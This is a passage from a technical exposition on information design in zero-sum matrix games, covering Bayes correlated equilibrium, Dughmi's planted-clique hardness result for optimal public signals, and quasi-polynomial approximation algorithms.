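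A sender who shares the receiver's interests should reveal everything, by Blackwell's result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist lies between shared interests and pure conflict. A politician wants policy to equal the state ω, while the lobbyist wants it to equal αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed position that the industry favours. If each one's loss is proportional to the squared distance between the actual policy and the policy they want, the lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study when α is above 1/2 and no study when it is below. ω* makes no difference, however extreme, because disclosing information can't change the average policy.

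If the sender stands outside two opposed players, val can be concave, convex or neither, as the diagonal games and the running example showed. Kazıklı and colleagues prove a contrasting result for a receiver who tries to guess the state, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the sender's payoff varies continuously with the receiver's belief, then either full disclosure or silence is optimal at every prior. Continuity requires the sender to be indifferent between two guesses whenever the receiver finds them equally good and better than the rest. This forces the sender's payoff to be a positive or negative multiple of the receiver's, apart from amounts that depend only on the state, so the sender is in effect either her partner or her opponent.

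The prosecutor gains from partial disclosure because the payoff jumps at 1/2. In the running example, the val function has no jumps, but partial disclosure is still the only way to gain.

### Private recommendations and Bayes correlated equilibrium

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method extends easily to several receivers who all hear the same announcement. It is harder to extend to private messages when the receivers care about each other's actions, because a player's belief about the state is no longer enough to determine what the player should do. In the running example, a column player who thinks the states equally likely can safely choose Right if the row player knows no more than the column player does, but loses 2 by choosing Right if the row player knows the state.

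Bergemann and Morris work with actions instead of beliefs. The principal privately recommends a row to the row player and a column to the column player. Let r(i, j | θ) be the probability of recommending row i and column j in state θ. The players will follow these recommendations only if neither gains by disobeying. For the row player this means that, for every recommended row i and every alternative k,

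Σ_θ Σ_j λ_θ r(i, j | θ) (A^θ_ij − A^θ_kj) ≥ 0.

For the column player, who wants the payoff to be low, it means that for every recommended column j and alternative l,

Σ_θ Σ_i λ_θ r(i, j | θ) (A^θ_ij − A^θ_il) ≤ 0.

Bergemann and Morris call these obedience constraints, and a rule r that satisfies them is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. With only one state, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is the correlated equilibrium that Aumann introduced in 1974.

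Recommendations are enough to reproduce the outcome of any private scheme. Whatever messages the principal sends, each leads a player to some action, and the principal could send the name of that action instead. The player now knows no more than before and is still willing to take it. (This argument lets the principal choose among equilibria, which is a strong assumption in general but harmless in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria pay the same.)

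The obedience constraints are linear in the probabilities r. When a player updates by Bayes' rule, both sides of each constraint are divided by the probability of the recommendation, which cancels. The principal's payoff, Σ λ_θ r(i, j | θ) A^θ_ij, is also linear, so a linear program finds the best private scheme. For the running example, the program has 12 unknown probabilities, 8 obedience constraints and 2 equations that make the probabilities sum to one in each state. At the even prior its maximum is 2, which is V_row. One solution recommends Top in state 1, Bottom in state 2, and Right in both. The column player obeys because playing Left or Middle would also lose 2 on average.

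The program is also useful when there is no principal. Bergemann and Morris stress that the Bayes correlated equilibria include every outcome that could occur, whatever information the players have. An observer who knows the running example and its even prior, but not what the players know, can conclude that the row player's expected payoff is between 0 and 2.

Outside zero-sum games, the best private scheme is less predictable. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a government wants two firms to invest as often as possible. The state is bad or good with equal probability. Say investing pays a firm −1 in the bad state and 0.55 in the good one. If the firms don't affect each other, the government can get each one to always invest in the good state and to invest 55% of the time in the bad one.

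If each firm gains an extra 0.05 when both invest, the government should give both the same advice, and they invest together in the bad state about 63% of the time. If each instead loses 0.05 when both invest, then in the bad state the government should advise exactly one firm to invest, without telling it that the other was advised not to. Each firm then invests in the bad state half the time, compared with about 48% if the government always gave both the same advice.

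What the players already know can limit what the principal achieves. A weak clue may make no difference. For example, a single firm with a private clue that is right 60% of the time would still refuse to invest on its own, and the government can achieve as much as before. In the running example, though, even a weak clue matters. If the column player has a private clue that is right with probability q, the principal's best private scheme earns the row player 4 − 4q instead of 2. At q = 0.6, that is 1.6.

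A linear program has a dual, which can be used to prove that a proposed solution is optimal. In *Information Design in Smooth Games*, Smolin and Yamashita (2025) provide such a proof as an incentive contract that would lead a fully informed agent to choose the same outcome. Their main theorem assumes that each player chooses a real number and has a payoff that is differentiable and concave in that number, with a finite maximiser, so it doesn't cover finite matrix games.

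### Private information first, a public signal second

In 2020, Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva showed how to use beliefs and concave envelopes again by splitting the principal's problem into two steps. First, the principal takes a common starting belief μ and finds the best private information to add, using only schemes with no public component. This gives a payoff w(μ). Second, a public signal splits the prior into several starting beliefs, and the best total payoff is the concave envelope of w at the prior.

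A principal who favours the row player in a zero-sum game needs only the first step. The best private scheme gives the principal V_row, which is already concave, so a public signal adds nothing. If the principal has no private channel, there is no first step, so w equals val and only the second step remains to be solved.

### Why a shared announcement removes the linear program

The principal's problem gets harder when the principal has fewer options. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single receiver, because one announcement per action is enough. If the judge would convict after either of two announcements, the prosecutor can merge them, and the judge will still convict at the averaged belief. The prosecutor then only has to choose the probabilities of a short list of recommendations.

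In a matrix game, publicly recommending one row and one column generally fails. If the principal in the diagonal game publicly recommends Top and Left, the column player will expect Top and switch to Right. The players need to randomise, and merging two announcements changes how they do so. At beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, the row player chooses Top with probability 3/4 and 1/4 respectively. If the principal merges the two announcements with equal weights, the belief and the probability of Top both become 1/2. The principal would need to label announcements with mixed strategies, of which there are infinitely many, instead of a short list of actions.

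The obstacle is also visible in the algebra. Let ν^σ_θ be the probability that the state is θ and the announcement is σ, and let x^σ be the row player's mixture after hearing σ. The principal wants to maximise

Σ_σ min over j of Σ_θ Σ_i ν^σ_θ x^σ_i A^θ_ij.

Finding the best ν is a linear program when the mixtures x^σ are fixed, and so is finding the best mixtures when ν is fixed. When both are unknown, the formula multiplies them and is no longer linear. Private recommendations avoid this product because r(i, j | θ) is itself the probability of a cell, and the principal can correlate the row with the column. After a public announcement, the players randomise separately, so the probability of a cell has to be the product of the row and column probabilities.

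Solving the two linear programs in turn doesn't solve this problem, because the process can stall. In the running example, this happens at the even prior if it starts with two uninformative announcements and the row player tosses a fair coin after each. As long as the row player keeps tossing the coin, Right yields a payoff of 0 under any announcements, so changing the announcements can't help. Changing the row player's mixtures can't help either, because Right yields 0 against any mixtures while the announcements are uninformative. The payoff stays at 0, although the best scheme earns 1.

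In the running example, one of the pure rows, Top or Bottom, is optimal at each belief, so the principal needs only two announcements, one for each row, and a single linear program finds the three-in-four scheme. The diagonal game has no such short list of announcements, because the optimal mixture is different at every belief.

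## The first hardness result, 2014: finding the best public signal

A principal who must speak publicly can't use the linear program that finds the best private scheme. In 2014 Dughmi showed that no other method can quickly find the best public scheme either, assuming that a much-studied problem about random networks is as hard as it appears. Finding the best split of the prior is hard even though val(μ) is easy to compute for any single belief and the best scheme has a short description.

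### From one belief to the best split

With two states, the principal can compute val at many beliefs between 0 and 1, plot the results and draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above them. This becomes impractical as the number of states grows. If we round every probability to a multiple of 1/10, there are 11 beliefs over two states and about 43 trillion over a hundred states. The best scheme for a hundred states needs at most a hundred posteriors, but the principal still has to find them.

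A problem with a huge search space can still be easy, since a clever algorithm may avoid most of the search. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. They may also allow an additive error ε, so the algorithm only has to find a scheme whose payoff is within ε of the best. Doubling every payoff doubles the error, so ε is meaningful only relative to the range of payoffs in the game.

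Nobody can yet prove outright that finding the best scheme takes more than polynomial time. Checking whether a proposed scheme reaches a given payoff is easy, and the P versus NP question asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Researchers therefore prove hardness by reduction, showing that a fast algorithm for the new problem would give a fast algorithm for an older one that they believe has none. Dughmi starts from the planted clique problem.

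### The planted clique problem

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by an edge, and a clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Fortnow's example is a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. In the planted clique problem, a random graph is built by tossing a fair coin for each pair among n nodes to decide whether it gets an edge, then choosing k nodes at random and adding every missing edge between them. The task is to find those k nodes given only the finished graph.

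Kunisky and Mao (2026) recall in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that the coin tosses alone produce cliques of only about 2 log₂ n nodes, which is about 80 in a graph with a trillion nodes. A planted clique of 10,000 nodes would therefore be unmistakable once found, and searching all sets of about 80 nodes would lead to it. That search takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps, and a trillion nodes have about 10^841 sets of that size.

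A quicker method is to look for nodes with unusually many neighbours. In this graph a typical node has 500 billion neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500,000, and belonging to the clique adds only about 5,000. Counting neighbours works once k is somewhat larger than √n, which is a million here. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed in 1998 how to use an eigenvector of the graph's matrix to find cliques of order √n in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of any smaller order, and the planted clique conjecture is that none exists.

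Dughmi assumes that, for some clique size k that grows faster than (log n)² but more slowly than √n, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers the planted clique with a probability that stays above a fixed positive number as n grows. Several versions of the conjecture are in use, but the choice between them now matters less. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, prove that most of them are equivalent, including versions about detecting only whether a graph contains a planted clique.

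### Where the conjecture stands in late 2026

In September 2026 Kunisky and Mao still described the conjecture as widely believed. Their algorithms improve the running time only for cliques of order √n. For a clique of 0.33√n nodes, they reduce it from about n³ to roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In all known algorithms, the exponent rises as the clique shrinks relative to √n, so no single polynomial bounds the running time for cliques of smaller order. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, trust the conjecture enough to build an encryption scheme on it, together with a second assumption about noisy equations. They need a stronger form of the conjecture, in which even some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time fail.

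Other trusted conjectures were disproved that autumn, including the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. The planted clique conjecture never depended on ETH. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that the algorithm that refuted ETH applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but not to hard problems in general. That algorithm is also only slightly faster than exponential, which is much slower than the quasi-polynomial time in which we can already find planted cliques.

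The refutations are still a reason for caution. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people believed two of the other fallen conjectures. The first reason given is that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which, according to the draft, is not mathematical evidence. The planted clique conjecture relies partly on a similar record of failed attempts. Theorems also support it, proving that certain forms of random local search, statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomial algorithms fail on cliques of order below √n. They are firmer evidence, but they cover only those methods. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, so a proof may be a long way off.

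### The network security game

Dughmi turns a graph into a zero-sum game in which a good public scheme has to reveal where the cliques are. The row player is an attacker and the column player is a defender. The state θ is a vulnerable node, and every node is equally likely to be vulnerable. Only the principal knows which node is vulnerable, and the principal wants to help the attacker.

The attacker picks a node a, and the defender picks a set D of up to d nodes to protect. The attacker earns 1 if there is an edge between a and θ, and pays a penalty ρ for each protected node among the two:

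payoff = (1 if a and θ share an edge, otherwise 0) − ρ × (number of nodes in D that are a or θ).

Here is a small example with two separate triangles:

```
    1           4
   / \         / \
  2---3       5---6
```

Suppose the defender can protect one node and ρ is 4/5. Suppose also that the principal announces which triangle contains the vulnerable node, and it is the left one. The attacker's best strategy is to choose each of its corners with probability 1/3. The attack hits an edge with probability 2/3, because it fails only when the attacker picks the vulnerable node. Whichever corner the defender protects has probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of being the vulnerable node, the attacked node or both. The expected penalty is therefore 4/5 × 5/9 = 4/9, which leaves the attacker an expected payoff of 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9.

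The same calculation for other announcements gives these equilibrium payoffs:

| What the principal announces | Chance of hitting an edge | Expected penalty | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 11/45 | 4/45 ≈ 0.09 |
| A mixed group: {1, 2, 4} or {3, 5, 6} | 4/9 | 4/15 | 8/45 ≈ 0.18 |
| The vulnerable node | 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| The triangle | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| Two corners of a triangle, one of them vulnerable | 4/5 | 12/25 | 8/25 = 0.32 |

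If the principal says nothing, the attacker usually picks a node in the wrong triangle or the vulnerable node itself. The mixed groups are as large as the triangles but contain fewer edges, so they help less. Naming the vulnerable node guarantees a hit, but the defender hears the name too and always protects that node.

The last row shows that naming the triangle isn't the best scheme in such a small graph. If the players hear that node 1 or node 2 is vulnerable, the attacker picks node 3 with probability 3/5 and nodes 1 and 2 with probability 1/5 each, which wastes fewer attacks on the vulnerable node. In a large clique this advantage almost disappears, because an attacker who picks at random from k nodes wastes only one attack in k. A narrower announcement also makes the defender's task easier.

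(The table follows the definition of the game, which counts a protected node once if the attacker happens to pick the vulnerable node. A later formula in the paper counts it twice. That would make naming the node better than naming the triangle here, but the theorems hold under either rule.)

Now suppose the graph is large and an announcement narrows the vulnerable node down to a group of s nodes, all equally likely. If the attacker also picks at random from this group, the chance of a hit is essentially the group's density, the fraction of its pairs that have an edge. The defender's d nodes include the vulnerable node with probability at most d/s, and the same bound holds for the attacked node, so the expected penalty is at most 2ρd/s. The attacker therefore wants groups that are dense and also large compared with ρd. Dughmi sets ρd = k/150, so the expected penalty in a group of k nodes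 is at most 1/75.

In a random graph, any large group has a density of about 1/2 unless it overlaps heavily with a planted clique. The attacker therefore gets about 1/2 if the principal reveals nothing. Under full disclosure, the attacker gets at most 1 − ρ, which is zero or less if ρ is at least 1. To do much better than 1/2, the principal has to find planted cliques. Announcing a single clique would hardly change the average payoff, because it would contain the vulnerable node with a probability of only k/n. So Dughmi plants about 3n/k cliques, which together cover most of the graph.

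### Announcing the clique earns at least 0.8

A given node is outside all 3n/k cliques with probability about e^(−3), or 5%, so the cliques almost certainly cover at least 90% of the nodes. The principal numbers the cliques in any order and announces the number of the first one that contains the vulnerable node, or "none" if no clique does. The attacker then picks at random from the nodes that would have led to the same announcement.

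If such a group lies in a clique and has s nodes, the attack hits an edge with probability 1 − 1/s. The penalty is at most 2ρd/s, and the group occurs with probability s/n, so it adds at most 2ρd/n to the average penalty, regardless of its size. Together, the roughly 3n/k groups add at most about 6ρd/k = 0.04. The attacker therefore earns at least roughly 0.9 − 0.04, and Dughmi uses the looser bound of 0.8.

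Whoever planted the cliques could write this scheme down immediately. The hardness result concerns how well an algorithm can do when it sees only the finished graph.

### Any scheme that earns more than 0.5 gives the cliques away

Suppose that an algorithm produces some scheme, of whatever form, that earns the attacker at least 0.5 + ε. Dughmi extracts pieces of the planted cliques from it by doing the following for each announcement:

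1. Solve the game at the resulting posterior to get the attacker's mixed strategy.
2. Delete from the posterior, and from this strategy, every node with a probability above 2/(ρd).
3. Find the set T of ρd/2 nodes with the most edges to what remains of the posterior, weighting each edge by the probability of the node it leads to.

Deleting nodes in step 2 removes little of the attacker's payoff, because the defender can protect some of those nodes at random. Probabilities sum to one, so at most ρd/2 nodes can exceed the limit in the posterior and at most ρd/2 in the attacker's strategy. A defender who protects d of the deleted nodes at random therefore covers each with probability at least 1/ρ. Whenever the vulnerable or attacked node is a deleted node, the expected penalty is at least 1, enough to cancel anything the attacker could earn from an edge. The attacker's payoff is therefore at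 most the probability of hitting an edge between the remaining nodes. Replacing the attacker's strategy with a random choice from T can only raise that probability.

No remaining node has a large probability, so the posterior is spread over many nodes, as is the choice from T. With high probability, the original coin tosses produce a density of at most 0.5 + ε/2 between two large sets of nodes. The other ε/2 of the payoff must come from edges added with the planted cliques.

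The posteriors average to the prior, which gives each clique probability k/n. So however many announcements point to a clique, it can contribute at most k/n times its largest share of any set T. The contributions of the 3n/k cliques must add up to at least ε/2, so this largest share averages at least ε/6 across the cliques. Therefore a fixed fraction of the cliques, depending on ε, each overlap substantially with one of the sets.

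If T overlaps substantially with the clique, the algorithm can recover the whole clique. It draws a random sample from T whose size is a multiple of log n, then tries every subset of the sample, of which there are only polynomially many. Some of the sampled nodes lie in the clique, so one of the subsets consists of exactly those nodes. The nodes with edges to every member of that subset include the entire clique and a few others. The algorithm removes the others by keeping only the nodes with at least k − 1 neighbours in this group.

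### Many cliques are as hard to find as one

So far, the argument shows that a good scheme reveals many planted cliques. But the conjecture is about a graph with only one, and finding some cliques might be easier when there are many. Dughmi rules this out with an "amplification lemma", which shows that if a polynomial-time algorithm can recover a constant fraction of any number of planted cliques with constant probability, then there is also a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers a single planted clique with constant probability.

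To prove it, take a graph with one planted clique and plant r − 1 more at random. The result has the same distribution as a graph with r planted cliques. This distribution doesn't depend on which clique was planted first, so the algorithm cannot treat the original differently from the added ones. Suppose the algorithm recovers a fraction α of the cliques with probability q. On average it then recovers at least a fraction qα of them, and by symmetry it recovers each clique, including the original, with probability at least qα. We can identify the original in the algorithm's list by checking which set was already a clique before we added the others.

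Counting edges is enough to tell a graph with many planted cliques from a purely random one, so the corresponding claim about detection is false. A purely random graph has about n²/4 edges, give or take an amount of order n, and n/k planted cliques add on the order of nk more. In the graph with a trillion nodes, a single clique of 10,000 raises the number of edges by less than a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, while a hundred million such cliques raise it by about 7,000 standard deviations.

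The symmetry argument fails because an algorithm can detect cliques without finding any particular one. If we plant r − 1 cliques in a graph to test whether it already had one, the edge count will be high either way. Finding and detecting a single clique are equally hard by Hirahara and Shimizu's equivalence, but with many cliques the two tasks differ in difficulty. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) treats detecting several cliques as a separate problem and compares lower bounds with the performance of three tests.

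### What the two theorems rule out

Suppose there were a polynomial-time algorithm for the best public scheme. Given a graph with one planted clique, we could plant the rest, write down the security game and run the algorithm. Its scheme would earn the attacker at least 0.8, so we could extract a constant fraction of the cliques, and with constant probability the original would be among them. This would contradict the conjecture. The argument also rules out approximation algorithms with an error of up to almost 0.3, because it only needs a scheme that earns clearly more than 0.5.

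The proof fixes only the product ρd = k/150. Dughmi divides it between the two factors in two ways, which give the two theorems:

| | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes the defender can protect, d | 1 | k/150 |
| Penalty per node, ρ | k/150 | 1 |
| Number of columns | About n | More than any polynomial in n |
| Range of payoffs | −k/150 to 1 | −2 to 1 |
| An error of 0.3 as a share of this range | About 45/k | 1/10 |

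Under the planted clique assumption, Theorem 4.1 rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best public scheme for all games whose matrices are written out in full. The proof also rules out an FPTAS, an algorithm that keeps the error within any chosen fraction ε of the payoff range and runs in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. With ε set slightly below 45/k, 1/ε is about k/45, so an FPTAS would still run in time polynomial in n. The proof doesn't rule out a PTAS, which only has to run in polynomial time for each fixed ε, because 45/k shrinks towards zero as the graph grows.

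For a family of games with payoffs between −1 and 1, Theorem 4.2 does rule out polynomial-time algorithms that come within a certain constant ε of the best payoff. Rescaling the security game's payoffs to that range shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.2. But the defender now has too many possible sets to list, so the input describes the game by its graph and the numbers d and ρ.

Players can still solve this game quickly at any given belief. The payoffs depend on the defender's mixed strategy only through the probability of protecting each node. These n probabilities add up to at most d, and a linear program of polynomial size finds the best ones. The hardness therefore still comes from choosing what to disclose.

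Neither choice of d and ρ proves hardness for a fixed error in a game written out in full. If both were constants, groups of constant size would be large enough for the attacker, and a simple search finds many cliques that small in a random graph. The product ρd therefore has to grow with the graph, which requires either larger payoffs or more columns. In the second game, writing out all the columns would take longer than finding the planted cliques by exhaustive search, so the conjecture doesn't imply that the written-out game is hard.

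The result limits what economists can expect from a theory of public disclosure. Dughmi (2019), in *On the hardness of designing public signals*, concludes that there is no "simple" characterisation of the best public schemes when several players receive the signal. The concave envelope describes the best payoff exactly in every game, but if the conjecture is true, no general algorithm can turn that description into a scheme in polynomial time.

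### What the theorems leave open

Dughmi left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a fixed error when the matrices are written out. Quasi-polynomial time seemed a more attainable goal, since planted cliques can be found in that time. Results on a related problem were somewhat encouraging. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can find a nearly best equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game, and Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer had used planted cliques to argue that no polynomial one can. Similar methods might find individual posteriors that are good for the row player, but a scheme's posteriors must also average to the prior, and Dughmi saw no obvious way to combine them so that they would.

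The other gap is that both theorems assume the planted clique conjecture, which is about typical random graphs and could be false even if P and NP differ. A fast algorithm for planted cliques would undo both proofs, though it wouldn't by itself find good schemes in other games. Hirahara and Shimizu show that the conjecture is equivalent to a worst-case statement, but only for incompressible graphs, which have no description much shorter than a full list of their edges. A proof that assumed only that P and NP differ would be safer, and papers from 2015 and 2016 took up both this question and the one about fixed errors.

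## Algorithms for near-optimal public signals

For games whose matrices are written out in full, Dughmi's theorems do not rule out efficient algorithms when there are few states or when the principal can accept a fixed error. Payoffs below lie between −1 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and the aim is a public scheme that earns the row player a payoff within ε of the best possible.

### A grid of beliefs

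The two-state method of computing val at evenly spaced beliefs extends to any number of states. The principal takes a grid of all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/N, computes val at each grid belief μ, and looks for weights α_μ that

maximise Σ α_μ val(μ), subject to Σ α_μ μ = λ and every α_μ ≥ 0.

The values val(μ) are now fixed numbers, so this is a linear program. The resulting scheme still needs at most M announcements, no matter how fine the grid is.

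Restricting the posteriors to the grid lowers the row player's expected payoff only slightly, because val changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Suppose the best scheme uses a posterior μ that lies between grid points. Then μ is a weighted average of grid beliefs that differ from it by at most 1/N in each probability, and so by at most M/N in total. The principal can split μ into these grid beliefs. The posteriors still average to the prior, and the row player loses at most M/N. Bhaskar and colleagues use this argument, which shows that N = M/ε keeps the loss to at most ε.

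In the running example with an even prior, a grid of tenths misses both peaks of val. The grid beliefs nearest to 1/4 are 0.2 and 0.3, where val is 0.8, so the program returns a scheme worth 0.8 instead of 1. This loss of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.8 allowed by the general bound, scaled to payoffs as large as 4. A grid of quarters gives the exact answer.

The size of the grid for ε = 0.1 shows where this method stops being practical:

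| States M | N = M/ε | Grid beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 496 |
| 5 | 50 | 316,251 |
| 10 | 100 | about 4.3 trillion |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 10^143 |

For any fixed number of states, the grid grows polynomially in 1/ε, so the method is an FPTAS. Dughmi's hardness result therefore depends on the number of states growing.

With a single receiver, the principal may not need to round. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) covers a receiver who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The beliefs at which two of the receiver's options tie lie on flat surfaces, which divide the space of beliefs into cells. For a fixed number of states, there are only polynomially many cells, and the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time. A matrix game such as the diagonal game has no such cells, because the players' mixed strategies change whenever the belief does.

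### Sampling from a posterior

The grid above gets finer as the number of states grows. In *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling*, Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015) showed that N need depend only on the number of actions and ε. They extended an idea that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had used in 2003 to find approximate equilibria. For zero-sum games, the core of the argument involves only the number of columns, c.

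Let μ be a posterior from the best scheme, and let x be the row player's optimal strategy at μ. Draw s states independently from μ, and let μ̃ be the belief that assigns each state a probability equal to its share of the draws.

Now hold x fixed and consider one column. At the belief μ̃, the row player's expected payoff against this column is the average of s independent numbers between −1 and 1. The expected value of that average is the payoff at μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives

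Pr(the payoff falls short by more than δ) ≤ e^(−sδ²/2).

With c columns, the probability of such a shortfall against at least one of them is at most c e^(−sδ²/2). If there is none, x still guarantees the row player val(μ) − δ at μ̃, and switching to a better strategy can only help. If there is one, the value can't fall by more than 2, the width of the payoff range. The expected value after sampling is therefore at least

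val(μ) − δ − 2c e^(−sδ²/2).

Setting δ = ε/2 and s = 8 ln(4c/ε)/ε², rounded up, makes the total loss at most ε.

Each draw picks state θ with probability μ_θ, so the possible beliefs μ̃, weighted by their probabilities, average to μ and therefore form a split of μ. Splitting every posterior of the best scheme this way gives a valid scheme that loses at most ε and whose posteriors all have probabilities that are multiples of 1/s. The linear program on the grid with N = s finds a scheme at least as good, so the principal doesn't have to draw any samples.

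This also resolves the difficulty Dughmi saw in combining good posteriors so that they average to the prior. The sampling argument guarantees that some combination of grid beliefs works, and the linear program finds one.

There are M^s sequences of s draws, so the running time is roughly M raised to the power log(c/ε)/ε². With about n states and about n columns, this is n^(O(log n/ε²)), which is quasi-polynomial for fixed ε. If c is fixed, s doesn't grow with the game, so the method is a PTAS.

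(Cheng and colleagues' own bound for zero-sum games comes from preserving all n² entries of the averaged matrix, as does the short version of the proof in slides by Cheng (2017). Counting columns alone changes only a constant in the exponent when rows and columns are equally numerous, but it shows that extra rows don't require extra draws.)

With 100 states, 100 columns and ε = 0.1, the sampling formula gives s = 6,636, so there are 10^13,272 sequences of draws. Many of them produce the same belief, but about 5 × 10^222 different beliefs remain. The plain grid needs only 10^143 beliefs, since N = 1,000 is enough. With the same c and ε, the sampling formula gives a coarser grid than the plain one only if there are more than about 660 states.

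A sharper calculation shows that the expected size of the worst shortfall across c columns is at most √(2 ln c / s), so s = 2 ln c/ε² draws are enough. With one column, the expected worst shortfall is zero, so a single draw is enough. That draw makes the players certain of one state. This is full disclosure, which is best when the column player has no choice. In the example, the sharper bound gives 922 draws and about 6 × 10^139 beliefs, which is still far too many to list. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows, but the algorithm is impractical for a game of this size.

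Computing approximate equilibria of ordinary two-player games presents a similar difficulty. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, polynomial-time algorithms can find strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses the quasi-polynomial sampling method as the benchmark for arbitrarily small fixed errors.

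### Listing strategies instead of beliefs

A year before the sampling result, Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Signaling in Quasipolynomial Time*, had reached quasi-polynomial time by listing possible equilibria instead of possible beliefs. By Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's theorem, every equilibrium has a close substitute in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. For any pair of such mixtures, the beliefs at which they form an approximate equilibrium satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so two announcements that lead to the same pair can be merged. The principal therefore needs at most one announcement per pair, and a linear program gives the probabilities.

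In a zero-sum game, the list can be shorter because it needs only the row player's mixed strategies, with one announcement for each. Once these strategies are fixed, only the announcement probabilities are unknown, and a linear program finds the best ones.

This works well if the row player has few rows. With two rows, the list can contain the eleven mixtures that play Top with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Rounding any mixture to the nearest of these changes the payoff against each column by at most 0.1. For 100 states and 100 columns, the linear program has 1,111 unknowns, and an ordinary computer solves it almost at once. Searching through beliefs for the same game would require a grid of at least 10^139 points.

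With r rows, mixtures based on slightly more than 2 ln c/ε² draws are enough, so the list has at most about r^(2 ln c/ε²) entries. The number of states affects only the size of the program for each entry. Together, the methods so far run in polynomial time for any fixed ε if at least one of the numbers of states, rows and columns stays fixed, and need quasi-polynomial time only when all three grow.

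The 2014 and 2015 algorithms also apply to games that aren't zero-sum, if the number of players is fixed, but the guarantee is weaker. The players may reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which each could gain up to ε by deviating, and this small relaxation can change the principal's payoff considerably. In a zero-sum game, every approximate equilibrium gives a payoff close to the value of the game, so the principal can compare schemes without this complication.

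### Noise stability

The number of draws grows with the number of columns because the column player will choose any single column that sampling errors make look much worse for the row player, even if all the other payoffs are accurate. Some other objectives are less sensitive to these errors, and Cheng and colleagues define a property called noise stability to measure this sensitivity.

Suppose the principal's payoff at belief μ is g(t), where t is a list of n expected quantities, such as the payoffs against n columns. A random process then corrupts some of these inputs, changing them to anything between −1 and 1. Let R be the random set of corrupted inputs. The process is α-light if each input belongs to R with probability at most α, although the errors may be correlated in any way. The function g is β-stable if, for every t, every α and every α-light process,

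E[min g(t')] ≥ g(t) − αβ,

where the minimum is over all lists t' that agree with t outside R. In other words, even the most damaging errors lower the expected payoff by no more than β times the probability that any one input is hit.

Cheng and colleagues combine this with a second condition, which limits the effect of small errors in all inputs at once. The function g is L-Lipschitz if changing every input by at most δ changes g by at most Lδ. If both conditions hold and s is at least 2 ln(2/α)/δ², sampling lowers the expected payoff by at most αβ + Lδ. The first term bounds the loss from large errors in a few inputs, and the second bounds the loss from small errors in the rest. If β and L stay fixed as the problem grows, the number of draws needed for a given ε also stays fixed, and the principal has a PTAS.

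A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, satisfies both conditions. A seller who knows more about the item than the bidders do can choose what to disclose, and earns the second-highest of the bidders' expected valuations. With valuations between 0 and 1, this payoff is 2-stable, since an error can lower it only by affecting one of the top two bidders. The number of draws therefore doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

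The minimum over c columns, by contrast, is as unstable as a function can be. Suppose every column gives the row player 1, and an error lowers one randomly chosen column to −1. Each column is hit with probability only 1/c, but the minimum always falls by 2, so β must be at least 2c. No function of c inputs with values between −1 and 1 needs a larger β. If the planted clique conjecture holds, the problem can be hard without stability. Cheng and colleagues construct a Lipschitz function that lacks it, for which even finding the best single belief then has no PTAS.

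Later work on public announcements to other audiences shows the same contrast. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) studies receivers whose payoffs don't depend on one another's actions. If they will follow advice that lowers their payoff by up to a small fixed amount, beliefs built from a fixed number of draws are enough, so the linear program has polynomial size. In the more general setting of *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which again gives quasi-polynomial time. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) finds a similar bound for a single receiver who may choose any nearly optimal action, so the principal must plan for the worst one.

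### The dual problem: putting prices on states

So far the principal has listed many candidate posteriors in advance and then chosen among them. The dual of the linear program offers a way to find useful posteriors one at a time. It assigns a price w_θ to each state, which gives every belief the cost w·μ = Σ w_θ μ_θ. The problem is to

minimise w·λ, subject to w·μ ≥ val(μ) for every belief μ.

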